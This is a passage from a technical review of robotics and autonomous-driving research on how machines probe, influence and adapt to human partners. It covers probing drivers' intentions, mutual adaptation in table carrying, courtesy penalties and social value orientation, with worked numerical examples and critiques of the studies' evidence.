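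The car also adjusted as it learned. When drivers were distracted, it moved back into its own lane and braked less sharply in front of them, and at the junction it stopped or even backed up to make space. A longer 2018 article by Sadigh and colleagues reports that probing also improves efficiency. The eight-person study measured only the car's belief about the driver, so it can't support that claim by itself.

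### From a driver's preferred speed to a different lane

Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, used what the car learned about the driver to steer the driver afterwards. Their autonomous car travels in the outer lane of a two-lane highway, ahead of a human driver who may want to go faster. If so, the car should get that driver into the inner lane. A passive car has trouble finding out whether the driver wants to go faster, because the driver can't go faster than the vehicle in front. It infers that the driver wants to travel at the car's speed, even when the car is holding the driver back.

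The probing car starts with 30 candidate speeds, all equally likely, and alternates five seconds of watching with five seconds of probing. Wang and colleagues maximize the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two beliefs are, instead of the fall in entropy. If evidence lowers the probability of "attentive" from 90 percent to 10 percent, the entropy doesn't change, so the entropy bonus is zero, but the divergence is about 0.53 bits. Their objective therefore favors actions that could prove the current belief wrong.

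In the simulation, both cars began at 20 meters per second, and the driver's true preferred speed was 25. After 50 seconds, the probing car's best estimate of that speed was 23.56 and the passive car's was 19.86. Wang and colleagues set the threshold for intervening at 23, so only the probing car intervened. It waited for the widest gap in the inner lane and braked to block the driver, who changed lanes and sped up by 20 percent.

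In a second simulation, the lane was about to end and the car had to learn how large a gap the driver would need to merge. The probing car estimated 48 meters and the passive car 109, compared with an average of 42 at that speed on a real American highway. The car then merged first and slowed to open a gap of the estimated size. With its better estimate, the probing car could open a smaller gap, and the surrounding traffic accelerated and braked 38 percent less.

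Wang and colleagues tested their method only on simulated drivers, not people. The simulated drivers followed the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for how a driver follows the vehicle ahead, and their preferences never changed. Wang and colleagues compared their method only with passive watching, so they did not test whether the divergence works better than the entropy bonus.

### States that give a goal away

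A probe can also work indirectly, by bringing a person to a point where their next ordinary action will reveal what they want. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, call such a point a *critical decision point*. The robot starts with a list of possible goals and, for each goal, a bank of plausible ways to pursue it. Averaging over that bank gives π_i(a | s), the probability that a person with goal i takes action a in state s. The robot then adds up the disagreement between every pair of goals:

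M(s) = Σ_{i<j} D(π_i(· | s), π_j(· | s))

D is any symmetric measure of the difference between two distributions. If M exceeds a threshold, s is a critical decision point. For example, a cook needs a spoon for both oatmeal and a parfait, so if the cook fetches one, you can't tell from that which dish the cook is making. If the next ingredient is salt for the oatmeal or sugar for the parfait, you can tell from the cook's choice.

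Ghose and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated kitchen where a person and a robot take turns cooking one of 30 recipes, and only the person knows which. The robot looks four moves ahead, considering the five most likely actions at each step. It favors actions that suit many recipes and that lead to situations where the person's choice will help reveal the recipe. In effect, the robot does the shared chores itself. For example, once it has gathered the ingredients common to salad and stew, the person has to put the kale in either the bowl or the pan.

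A recipe took 18.7 steps on average if nobody wasted a move. The table shows how many extra steps each method took, including in two trials where a real robot cooked with one of the researchers. Bayesian Delegation, an earlier method, infers the person's most likely goal from their actions and helps with it, without steering the person.

| Method | Simulation, average | Real robot, smoothie | Real robot, parfait |
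|---|---|---|---|
| Critical decision points | 0.70 | 1 | 3 |
| Same, ignoring earlier actions | 9.46 | 7 | 8 |
| Information gain | 7.02 | 7 | 8 |
| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 | 10 | 10 |

The information-gain method was adapted from the 2016 driving work. Ghose and colleagues report that it chose whichever action would change the belief most, even if that action didn't help make the dish, and that it once fetched an onion for a smoothie. This is good evidence against using that version in a kitchen, but weaker evidence against entropy bonuses in general, because the result also depends on how the researchers adapted the method and weighted its terms.

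The competitive test was hide-and-seek between two small wheeled robots. The hider followed one of several routes, and the seeker didn't know which. The hider also dodged whenever it saw the seeker, which made its route hard to infer. The seeker therefore showed itself just long enough to drive the hider toward a spot where the routes split, then moved out of view and watched which way the hider went. The seeker caught the hider sooner than either comparison method did in all four simulated environments.

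The planner needed about 27 time steps in tests with real robots, which ran five trials on each of six routes. Searching at random took 39 steps longer, and simply closing the distance took 24 steps longer. The seeker that simply closed the distance kept triggering the dodge, and its estimate of the route got worse.

A researcher drove the hider in those trials, and the simulated cooks never made a mistake or changed their minds. The robot also had the full list of goals in advance. These numbers show that the planner works when its assumptions hold, but the study didn't test it on people who knew nothing about it.

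### Who pays for the probe

The kitchen robot's probes were mostly useful work, since someone had to fetch the yogurt anyway. On the road, probing inconvenienced the other driver. When the car inched into the junction in the 2016 study, attentive drivers tended to slow down and not cross, so they lost their turn. On the highway, the passive car stayed in its lane. Its reward differed from the probing car's only in lacking the information bonus, so the probing car disturbed its neighbor only to improve its estimate. The planner had no term for the driver's inconvenience, which researchers began to account for in 2018.

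Distracted drivers face a different risk, because the car moves toward someone who may not be looking. In the experiments, Sadigh found that the car's ordinary reward was not enough to keep it at a safe distance, and it sometimes came dangerously close to the other vehicle or hit it.

A person's reaction to a probe may also not predict well what they do next. Sadigh and colleagues assumed that a driver's style stays fixed, but warned that a defensive driver might turn aggressive when the car probes. They did not test whether people would accept probing.

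In the merge example, suppose a nudge annoys attentive drivers, so they brake for the nudge but then brake for the actual merge only half the time. After seeing the driver brake, the car still calculates that merging is worth 1.6, but the true average is about −3.3, so waiting would have been better. The hide-and-seek robot could avoid a similar problem by moving out of the hider's sight until it returned to its route, but a car in the next lane stays in view.

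## 2016–2018: insisting or giving way in a shared task

Unlike a car merging in front of another driver, a robot carrying a table with someone shares that person's goal, although the two may disagree about how to reach it. While Sadigh and her colleagues worked on driving, roboticists at Carnegie Mellon University and the National University of Singapore studied when a robot should insist on its own way of doing a shared task and when it should follow its partner's.

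*Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation* (Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a person and a robot carrying a table through a door. The robot can leave the room facing the door or facing away from it. Facing the door is better because the robot's sensor can detect the exit, but the person doesn't know this and may start turning the table the other way. If the two push in different directions, the table doesn't move.

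A robot could get its way by always insisting, but its partner might stop trusting it or refuse to work with it. If it always followed its partner, it would often carry the table the worse way. Nikolaidis and colleagues wanted the robot to insist only with people who were likely to switch to its plan.

### A partner who may switch

Their planner needs a human model that allows for a change of mind. In the *bounded-memory adaptation model*, a person follows one of a few strategies, here turning the table clockwise or counterclockwise. The person remembers only the last k steps and takes the robot's strategy to be whichever one it followed most often in that time. If this differs from the person's own strategy, then at the next step the person

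- switches to the robot's strategy with probability α, or
- keeps to their own with probability 1 − α.

The number α is the person's *adaptability*. Someone with α = 0 never switches, and someone with α = 1 switches after the first disagreement. The model also includes a small chance of a random action, so one odd move doesn't mislead the robot.

The robot can see the table's angle and everyone's recent moves, but not α. A planning problem with this mix of visible and hidden quantities is called a *mixed-observability Markov decision process*, or MOMDP. The robot assigns a probability to each of five values of α (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) and updates these probabilities whenever the person switches or refuses to.

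Sadigh's probing car needed an entropy bonus because its full planning problem was too large to solve. The table problem has only 3,670 states, so a standard solver can approximate the full solution. That solution already includes the value of learning about the partner for the rest of the task, so the robot needs no separate bonus for it.

### Five steps with a table

Suppose a task lasts five steps. Each step earns 10 if both follow the robot's way, 6 if both follow the person's way, and 0 if they disagree. If the robot gives way at once, the pair earns 5 × 6 = 30.

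The robot could instead insist for one step and give way if the person doesn't switch. The first step then earns 0. The other four earn 40 if the person switches and 24 if not, so the expected total is:

α · 40 + (1 − α) · 24 = 24 + 16α

This is more than 30 only when α is above 0.375. A robot that considers all five values of α equally likely expects an α of 0.5, so insisting is worth 32 and the robot insists. The person's response then changes its belief:

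| Adaptability α | Before | After a refusal | After a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 40% |

After a refusal, the expected α falls to 0.25. Four steps remain, so giving way earns 24. Insisting once more would earn 18 + 12α, or 21 on average, so the robot gives way.

Whether insisting is worthwhile depends heavily on the length of the task. With 21 steps instead of five, insisting once would be worthwhile for any α above 0.075, because the pair would have 20 steps in which to benefit from a switch. In the researchers' own version, the pair earns a reward only on finishing, and the reward is worth less the later it comes, so a disagreement loses the pair time instead of points.

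### The table-carrying studies

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the planner online with a simulated version of HERB, a two-armed robot. Participants clicked a button to choose which way to turn the table. If the robot had chosen the same direction, they saw a video of the table turning. Otherwise, they saw a message that they and the robot had disagreed.

The researchers started the table at a slight angle that made the worse goal look closer, and they excluded anyone who initially preferred the robot's goal. The remaining 69 people were in three groups. One worked with the adaptive robot, one worked with a fixed robot that never gave way, and one did *cross-training*, an earlier method in which person and robot swap roles so that the robot can learn the person's preference.

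With the adaptive robot, 13 of 23 participants (57 percent) ended up doing the task the robot's way, compared with 6 of 23 (26 percent) after cross-training (p = 0.036). Everyone in the fixed robot's group switched, since they couldn't finish otherwise.

Participants rated the adaptive robot more trustworthy than the fixed one (p = 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05), but the two groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction. The adaptive robot's trust ratings were also no worse than those after cross-training, within a margin of half a point on a five-point scale. So the robot could get more people to do the task its way without an obvious loss of trust, at least over two short trials on a screen.

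*Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) also reported participants' comments. A fifth of those who worked with the fixed robot criticized it, for example as badly designed. About a quarter of those who worked with the adaptive robot remarked that it had adapted to them.

The length of the modeled person's memory also mattered. In a pilot study with 30 people, the researchers set k to 1, so the modeled person remembered only the previous step. In 23 percent of cases, person and robot kept swapping directions, like two pedestrians who keep stepping to the same side. When the person went back to their original direction, this matched the robot's last move, so the robot inferred that the person had adapted when they were actually insisting. With k = 3, the robot interpreted the same moves correctly.

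In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues applied the approach to robots that assist the person steering them. According to *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, an overview from the same year, teams again performed better with mutual adaptation than with a robot that only adapted to the user, and trust ratings were comparable.

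### People who expect the robot to give way

The model treats adaptability as a fixed trait. Two follow-up experiments in the 2017 article by Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that adaptability also depends on what the robot has done before.

In one experiment, 43 people carried the table in two rounds of two trials, with the robot's estimate of α reset between rounds. The researchers expected that people who got their way in the first round would trust the robot more and therefore be more willing to follow it in the second. Their trust did rise, but so did their confidence that their own way would work, and only 13 percent of them switched to the robot's way. Overall, 47 percent of participants followed the robot in the first round and 53 percent in the second, a difference that could easily be chance.

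In the other experiment, 58 people carried the table and then met the robot in a hallway, where either the person or the robot had to change sides. Of those who had kept to their own way with the table, 79 percent also refused to move over in the hallway. Several explained that they had seen the robot give way before and expected it to again. One wrote, "so I stood my ground". Those who had followed the robot with the table split evenly between moving over and refusing.

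Some partners had learned from the robot's giving way that holding out works. A robot that keeps meeting the same people would have to count this against giving way. The bounded-memory model can't represent this effect because nothing the robot does changes α. Planners from 2020 onward learned from data how a partner's strategy changes.

### Failing on purpose

In a second model, people learn what the robot can and can't do, then choose their own best action, which isn't always to follow the robot's example. Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues had a person and a robot clear a table together over three rounds in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017). The person put cups into a blue bin, and the robot put bottles into a red one.

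The robot had two weaknesses that the person didn't know about. It couldn't see a green bin, so when reaching for a bottle it might push that bin into the blue one and knock the blue one off the table. It also couldn't lift the farther bottle while it was full of water. The payoff is the number of objects in the bins at the end of a round:

| | Person clears cups | Also moves a bin | Also empties the bottle |
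|---|---|---|---|
| Robot stays idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Robot takes nearest bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Robot takes both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

This is again a Stackelberg game with the robot as leader. The robot picks a row, and the person gives a best response according to the payoffs they believe in. At first they see no reason to do anything except clear the cups. After seeing how a row turns out, they learn its true payoffs with probability α, which the researchers set to 0.9. (This α is the chance of learning something about the robot, whereas adaptability was the chance of copying it.)

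Suppose the robot goes for both bottles every time. The first round earns 0, because the robot fails. The second earns 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 on average, and the third earns 3.96, because the chance that the person has learned has risen to 99 percent. The total is 7.56, compared with 6.78 for taking only the nearest bottle each time and 6 for staying idle. The robot therefore starts with an action that will fail, because the failure shows the person what to do next. With only two rounds left, the order reverses, and staying idle is best.

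Nikolaidis and colleagues compared this robot with one designed on the assumption that people learn the whole table from seeing any one row. The comparison robot began with the nearest bottle, which carried a smaller penalty, and then went for both. Under that assumption, its expected total reward was 8.56. But seeing a bin fall teaches a person nothing about a bottle that is too heavy, so under the row-by-row model this plan earns only 4.6.

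Sixty people recruited on a university campus took part. Teams with the row-by-row robot earned 42 percent more than teams with the comparison robot, or 52 percent more when the experimenter told the robot after each round whether the person had learned. As the row-by-row model would predict, six of ten participants with the comparison robot didn't empty the bottle in the second round. The researchers' value for α was somewhat optimistic, since 73 percent of the row-by-row robot's partners gave the right response in the second round, rather than the expected 90 percent. All of them did by the third round.

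The extra information about the person greatly reduces the computation needed for planning. When the robot has to guess what the person has learned, each row can be untried, uncertain or known, so m rows give 3^m possible states. When it can ask, Nikolaidis and colleagues prove that once the person has learned a row, the robot should keep playing the best known row until the end. The number of calculations then grows only with m times the number of rounds.

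The experiment is good evidence that people learn about a robot piece by piece. It is weaker evidence for teaching them through deliberate failure, because the study had no group that the robot simply warned about the heavy bottle. Participants already needed some words to make sense of the failure, so the experimenter showed them an error message about motor torque and explained it. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) extended the bounded-memory model to robots that can speak.

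### Offering the comfortable grip

The handovers mentioned earlier, in which the robot's hold on an object steers the person's grip, involve no disagreement. Say taking a mug by the rim causes 1 unit of discomfort and taking it by the handle causes 2. Putting the mug down afterwards adds 4 more if the person is holding the rim and none if they are holding the handle. The rim is worse overall, at 5 units to the handle's 2, but people who don't think ahead will mostly choose it.

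Handover planners predict the person's choice of grip with the exponential formula from inverse reinforcement learning. They replace the reward with C, the discomfort of each arm posture that the robot's grip allows. For the mug, the formula gives a 73 percent chance that the person takes the rim, and the expected total discomfort is about 4.2. If the robot holds the mug by the rim, the person takes the handle and the total discomfort is 2.

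The robot is rewarded here for the person's comfort, so their interests coincide as long as C is right. In *Learning Human Ergonomic Preferences for Handovers*, Bestick, Pandya and colleagues (2018) admit that in their earlier planners they had "simply written down" a plausible formula for C. They worried that it might be wrong even for the average person, and more so for people whose age, injury or disability limits their movement.

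In the newer method, the robot learns C from how a person takes objects. It assumes that discomfort grows with the squared distance of each joint from a resting posture, and it keeps a belief about that posture and about how much each joint matters. After each handover, it updates this belief based on the grip the person chose. The robot can learn *actively*, by offering the object in the way it expects will lower the entropy of its belief most, or *passively*, by offering it in the way it currently believes is most comfortable.

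Five people took bicycle handlebars and a bicycle lock from a real robot. The active robot offered only the handlebars, whose two ends require very different arm postures, and the passive one offered only the lock. After one or two handovers, the active robot predicted people's later choices better, but then the passive one caught up. Four of the five participants preferred the passive robot. Everyone used the active robot first, so practice may explain part of that preference.

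Later planners get some of this information from the person's words. In *Intent-Handover* (2025), the robot uses the person's instruction and an image of the scene to predict how their hand will take the object, then grips it outside the region they will need.

### When the robot is wrong about which way is better

Bestick's robot had to find out what was good for its partner, whereas the table-carrying robot's designers gave it a score for each way of doing the task. In the online study, turning the table the robot's way earned a higher score because the sensor would face the door, but participants completed the task on screen whichever way they turned it. The 57 percent therefore measures how many people the robot swayed, and the benefit of swaying them is an assumption. The table-clearing study is stronger in this respect because the team's reward was the number of objects in the bins.

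The hallway experiment had even less basis for calling one side better. To guarantee a conflict, the researchers asked each participant which side they preferred and then gave the robot the same preference. In a separate test of the hallway task with 65 people, 48 percent moved over for the robot. Among those who had followed the robot in the table task but stood firm in the hallway, 29 percent said they were on the correct side because people should walk on the right. The robot's reward function did not include this social norm.

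The five-step example shows what such a gap can cost. Suppose the person has noticed that a table leg is loose, and turning the table the robot's way puts weight on it, so that way is really worth 2 a step instead of 10. The robot doesn't know this and still insists once, expecting to earn 32. The true average is:

α · 8 + (1 − α) · 24 = 24 − 16α

With a partner who never switches, the pair earns 24, 6 less than if the robot had given way at once. With a partner who always switches, the pair earns 8. Adaptable people, whom the planner was designed to guide, lose the most.

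A person's refusal doesn't correct the robot's mistake. The robot estimates only α, the person's adaptability, so it treats a refusal made for a good reason as unwillingness to adapt. It gives way to that person but will insist again with the next one.

A more careful robot could allow for the possibility that its partner knows about a problem like this. If people switch half the time whether or not they know of one, insisting stops being worthwhile once the chance of such a problem exceeds one in eight. If those who know never switch, the limit rises to one in four. But the repeated-trial study gives some reason to doubt that informed people would refuse to switch. Participants who trusted the robot more at the start, and those who were less sure of themselves, were more likely to follow it. Some of those who followed also came up with a reason for the robot's behavior, such as that it probably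 couldn't move backwards. Someone who thinks this way might drop a sound objection because they assume the robot has a better reason.

The assumption that the robot knows best is easiest to defend when the right choice depends on the robot's own body, such as how much its motors can lift or which way its sensor faces. Nikolaidis and colleagues contrast their game with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a model in which the robot tries to maximize the person's reward without knowing what that reward is. Neither model covers the case of the loose table leg, where each side knows something the other doesn't.

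## 2018–2019: aggressive plans and the first limits on them

The 2016 driving planner assumes that a driver knows the car's plan and chooses the best response to it. In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues argued that this only reverses the roles in older planners, so that the driver now has to adapt to a fixed plan. Such a car can be too aggressive because its plan relies on drivers making room in advance. Sadigh, Sastry and Dragan, who had worked on the 2016 planner, also co-wrote the 2018 paper.

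### A driver who can push back

The follower model also leaves out drivers who try to change the car's plan. Suppose a merge takes two steps, again with made-up rewards. First, the driver either leaves the gap open or speeds up to close it. Closing it lowers the driver's reward by 0.5. Then the car either moves in or waits. If it moves into an open gap, the driver brakes, and the car gets 5 and the driver −1. Moving into a closed gap lowers both rewards by 10.

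A planner that treats the driver as a follower assumes the car will move in whatever the driver does. The driver would then lose 10.5 by closing the gap and 1 by leaving it open, so the planner predicts an open gap and a payoff of 5 for the car. But once the gap has closed, the car does better by waiting (0) than by moving in (−10). The driver therefore loses only 0.5 by closing the gap, which is less than the 1 lost by braking to leave it open. A planner that accounts for this predicts a payoff of 0 for the car, which is a reason to look for another place to merge.

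Fisac and colleagues built this kind of reasoning into a long-horizon game. At each step the car acts, the driver sees the action and responds, and both then choose again. The planner starts from the last step and works backward:

Q_H(s, a_R, a_H) = r_H(s, a_R, a_H) + V_H(s_next)

P(a_H | s, a_R) ∝ exp(Q_H(s, a_R, a_H))

Q_R(s, a_R) = average over a_H of [r_R(s, a_R, a_H) + V_R(s_next)]

Here r is the reward for one step, and V is the total reward an agent can expect from the next state onward. V_H depends on what the car will do later, so the modeled driver may act now to change the car's next move. Each step is still a Stackelberg game, but the driver responds to half a second of the car's driving instead of its whole plan.

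The game covers ten steps, or five seconds. Describing both vehicles realistically takes eight numbers, too many for this calculation. The researchers kept three: the distance between the vehicles along the road, the difference in their speeds, and the robot car's position across the lanes. That gave a grid of about 74,000 states, assuming the driver stayed in the left lane. A larger version, with about 227,000 states, let the driver change lanes. The researchers solved both in advance and stored the results in a lookup table.

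A second planner steers the car. It uses a realistic vehicle model but looks only half a second ahead, then adds the long-horizon value of the state in which that half second ends:

R_R = Σ r_R(x, u_R, u_H) + V_R(final state)

### Merging and overtaking in simulation

Fisac and colleagues compared the short-horizon planner alone with the two-level planner on a simulated two-lane highway. They set both vehicles to favor the left lane and gave the robot car a slightly higher target speed than the driver's.

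| Starting position of the robot car | Short-horizon planner alone | Two-level planner |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead of the driver, right lane | Merges slowly | Merges quickly |
| Behind the driver, right lane | Overtakes but never merges | Overtakes and merges |
| Behind the driver, same lane | Speeds up, then brakes and stays behind | Changes lanes, overtakes and returns |

While overtaking, the two-level car reached almost 40 meters per second, about 5 above its target speed. The version that allowed the driver to change lanes first drove up close behind the driver, predicting that the driver would move over, and went around only if the driver didn't. The researchers called this "tailgating".

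They also tested whether the improvement came only from looking further ahead. They extended the short-horizon planner to two seconds and started its search from several different paths, which made it too slow for real-time use. It still failed to overtake. When a simulated driver held a steady 24 meters per second, the car braked abruptly and stayed behind because the planner predicted at every step that the driver would accelerate as hard as possible. This suggests that the failure came at least partly from the planner's assumption about what the driver knows, not just from the short horizon.

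When the researchers put the 2016 planner's response gradient back into the short-horizon planner, both versions of the two-level car tried to merge before passing the driver, and crashed. In some other situations the gradient made no difference. The researchers attribute the crashes to overconfidence that the driver would make way in advance. However, the simulated driver did know the car's path for the next half second, which is as far ahead as the short-horizon planner plans. The crashes may also have occurred because the planner assumed drivers take the next few seconds into account, while the simulated driver was a simpler, short-horizon model.

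The car's plan also depended on its confidence in its human model. This confidence can be represented by changing the exponent in the driver formula to β · Q_H, where a smaller β describes a driver who acts more randomly. The car overtook when β was 1 but stayed behind when β was below 0.3, because a less predictable driver made a collision more likely.

All of these results come from simulated drivers, and a maneuver counted as successful if the robot car ended up in front. The car's reward included a preference for being ahead. A more realistic human model can stop a car from relying on cooperation that won't come, but it gives the car no reason to avoid bothering people. Fisac and colleagues pointed out that whether the car avoids this depends on the reward function.

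### Charging the car for inconvenience

In *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) instead changed the reward function to penalize the car for the inconvenience it causes. They argued that as planners get better at optimizing, anything left out of the reward function has a larger effect on how the car drives.

They measured inconvenience against how well off the driver could have been. In terms of rewards (the paper uses costs, which are the same quantities with the sign reversed), the car maximizes:

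R_R = R_self − λ · max{0, R_H^alt − R_H(x, u_R, u_H*)}

R_self covers the car's own speed, comfort, safety and progress. R_H^alt is the driver's best possible reward in an alternative situation, and λ sets how much the driver's loss counts. Sun and colleagues considered three alternatives:

- The car is absent. The driver chooses the best path on a road without it.
- The car is helpful. It does whatever gives the driver the highest reward.
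- The car is steady. It keeps doing what it was doing a moment ago, and the driver responds to that.

Subtracting the driver's entire cost would be simpler, but it would also penalize the car for trouble it did not cause. Because of the max{0, …}, the car gets no credit for leaving the driver better off than in the alternative. Sun and colleagues based this on prospect theory, a model of decision-making in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

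### The weight and the baseline

In the earlier speed example, a robot car slows down in front of a driver who would like to travel at 30 meters per second. Let d be the amount by which the robot slows from 30. The driver then slows by d/2 and loses d²/2. If the driver could otherwise have had a reward of 0, the courteous robot maximizes:

−100 + 10d − d²/2 − λ · d²/2

The slope is 10 − (1 + λ)d, which is zero at d = 10/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the robot slows by 5 instead of 10.

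| λ | Robot slows by | Driver slows by | Robot's own reward | Driver's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | −50 | 50 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 | −62.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.25 | −78.1 | 3.1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.5 | −90.5 | 0.5 |

Halving the maneuver removes three quarters of the driver's loss and only a quarter of the robot's gain. This kind of courtesy penalizes influence without ruling it out, and no finite λ eliminates the slowdown entirely. Because the driver's loss grows with the square of d, a very small slowdown barely affects the driver, so some slowdown is always worthwhile for the robot.

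The baseline can matter more than the weight λ. Suppose the robot is traveling at 20 because it has just come up a steep hill. With the absent or helpful car as the baseline, the driver could still have lost nothing, so a robot with λ = 1 speeds up to 25. With the steady car as the baseline, the driver would have lost 50 anyway. Staying at 20 adds no inconvenience and suits the robot best, so it stays there however large λ is.

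Sun and colleagues found the same dependence in simulation. A driver waited to turn right while the robot car approached from the left. When the planner compared the driver's situation with one in which the robot car was absent or helpful, the penalty for going first was too high, so the robot car slowed to let the driver turn. When the comparison was with a robot car that held steady, the driver would have had to wait anyway, so the robot car went first without a penalty.

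In other simulations, all three baselines gave the same result, and only λ made a difference. When both vehicles started at 0.85 meters per second on a one-tenth scale road, the selfish car cut in closely and the driver braked. Raising λ widened the gap until the driver no longer had to brake. At 0.9 meters per second, the courteous car merged behind the driver instead. At a junction, the courteous car waited in the middle for an oncoming driver to pass before turning left, while the selfish car turned at once and made the driver brake.

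The helpful-car baseline led to the strangest maneuver. The robot car's lane was blocked, so it had to use the oncoming lane, where a driver was approaching. Another vehicle behind the robot car also wanted to get past. With a high enough λ, the robot car backed up to block that vehicle until the oncoming driver had gone by. The planner included courtesy only toward the oncoming driver, so it had no penalty for obstructing the vehicle behind. Sun and colleagues acknowledged that this might not be practical on real roads and left courtesy toward several people at once for future work.

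### What recorded drivers reveal about the weight

A designer could try to learn λ from how people drive. Sun and colleagues took 153 lane changes on Interstate 80 in California from NGSIM, a public set of highway recordings. They used 100 to learn a reward function by inverse reinforcement learning, once with a courtesy term and once without. They then planned paths for the other 53 and compared these with what the drivers had done.

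The paths planned with courtesy were much closer to the real ones and left more room for the driver behind. An extra term nearly always improves the fit to the data it was learned from, so the result on the 53 lane changes not used for learning is better evidence. It supports the idea that people consider the driver behind when they change lanes, but not necessarily out of courtesy, since someone who doesn't want to be hit from behind would also leave a longer gap.

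The fitted weights are also hard to interpret separately. Adding courtesy reduced the weight on speed about a hundredfold and raised one of the comfort weights by a similar factor. The learned λ was fitted together with these weights, so an engineer can't copy it into a planner that uses different ones.

*Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* (2026) reports more favorable evidence on how well recordings determine such weights. Its driving game reproduced the paths of 819 road users with an average error of 1.00 meter, compared with 1.46 for the traffic simulator SUMO. The study then varied one weight at a time for 120 of those road users and solved the game again. For at least 94 percent of the 120, the error rose noticeably when the weight on speed, acceleration or final position moved away from its fitted value. But the other weights stayed fixed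 during each test, so the study couldn't show whether changing one weight could make up for changing another, as may have happened in the courtesy fit.

Even a perfectly measured λ would only describe how courteous people are. Sun and colleagues conceded that the trade-off "remains a meta-parameter that is difficult to set", and that copying human drivers may not be desirable. A designer might prefer a car that is more courteous than people, especially when it has no passengers.

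How much a car loses by being courteous also depends on the traffic. *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)* compared five courtesy strategies across a simulated road network and found that courteous vehicles could themselves benefit, especially in heavy traffic. For the two simplest strategies, a given average level of courtesy worked better when all vehicles were equally courteous than when some were very courteous and others weren't. A planner that evaluates one encounter at a time would miss such benefits and might treat courtesy only as a loss.

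### Drivers who care about each other

Human drivers differ in how much they give way, and a car that could tell them apart would know whom it can expect to yield. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, borrowed a measure from psychology called *social value orientation*, or SVO. It describes how someone would divide rewards between themselves and another person, and it takes the form of an angle φ:

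utility = cos(φ) · (own reward) + sin(φ) · (other's reward)

At 0 degrees, a person is egoistic and counts only their own reward. At 45 degrees, they are prosocial and count their own and the other person's rewards equally, and at 90 degrees they are altruistic and count only the other person's. At −45 degrees, they are competitive and want to get more than the other person. In laboratory studies, about half of people are prosocial and about 40 percent are egoistic.

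Dividing the formula by cos(φ) gives (own reward) + tan(φ) · (other's reward), so tan(φ) plays much the same role as λ. In the speed example, a robot with φ = 45 degrees slows by 5, just as it does with λ = 1. Unlike the courtesy term, SVO needs no baseline, and it rewards the robot for making the driver better off. A negative φ makes the robot value the driver's loss. At −45 degrees, this cancels out the robot's own loss from slowing, so its utility rises steadily with d and it brakes to a standstill. This matters because Schwarting and colleagues suggest that a car could become more competitive while merging, as human drivers do.

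Schwarting and colleagues also changed the form of the game. Their planner looks for a Nash equilibrium instead of making the car the leader, because in many traffic situations it isn't clear who leads. In the speed example, this removes the influence entirely. The robot takes the driver's speed as given when it chooses its own, so it does best at 30, and so does the driver. In the made-up merge, the change removes less of the influence, because "the car moves in and the driver brakes" is also an equilibrium. To keep the computation manageable, the planner searches for an equilibrium near the current plans, with safety constraints built in, and this search could end at either equilibrium.

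To estimate a driver's angle, the planner predicts a path for each of several candidate angles and assigns higher probability to angles whose paths are closer to the one the driver takes. In a simulated merge, the estimate was uncertain while the vehicles were far apart and quickly approached the true value of 80 degrees once they interacted. It drifted away after the merge, because a driver with nobody nearby gives no sign of how much they care about others.

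Schwarting and colleagues tested the predictions on 92 real merges into congested traffic on US Highway 101. The baseline treated other vehicles as obstacles that keep to their lanes.

| Prediction method | Squared position error, relative to baseline |
|---|---|
| Other vehicles as obstacles | 1.000 |
| Game with egoistic drivers | 0.947 |
| Game with one fitted angle per driver | 0.821 |
| Game with an angle that changes during the merge | 0.753 |

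Most of the 25 percent improvement came from the angles, since the game itself contributed only about 5 percent. This is solid evidence that some drivers' paths make more sense if we assume the drivers take other people into account. It doesn't show that the car drives better among people, because the recorded drivers never encountered it. The researchers tested the car's own driving only in simulation. In one case, it waited to turn left while two egoistic drivers went by, then turned in front of an altruistic one who had slowed down.

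The angle also probably doesn't measure a personality trait. In one recorded merge, the driver in the lane looked egoistic at two seconds, more prosocial by five seconds as they dropped back, and egoistic again once the other car was in. Merging drivers were also significantly more competitive than those already in the lane (p < 0.002), although the same driver may merge at one moment and let others in at another.

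Later papers still use the angle, sometimes with questionable interpretations. *SocialTraj* (2025) describes a driver changing lanes at about 16 meters per second into a lane where the nearest car was going 7. When the driver braked hard, the method rated the driver as more cooperative, but a completely selfish driver would also have braked to avoid a crash. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) objects that a single angle can't distinguish a selfish driver, who cares about their own safety, from a reckless one, who cares about nobody's. It also says that drivers usually can't see where others are headed, so they can only care about things like the other person's safety and comfort.

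Giving a car an altruistic reward doesn't necessarily make it influence people less. In *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (2022), autonomous cars with such a reward learn to influence human drivers for the benefit of the group. The paper argues that relying on people to guide traffic is unsafe because their altruism varies so much. A driver whom these cars hold up to help others may still end up worse off, because the reward adds everyone's outcomes together.

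### When the encounter changes what the driver wants

Courtesy and SVO both need a reward function for the other driver. The most accurate of the prediction methods let each driver's weights change during the merge. If the driver in the lane really came to care more about the merging car because it was pushing in, then the encounter changed the reward function that a planner would use to measure harm to that driver.

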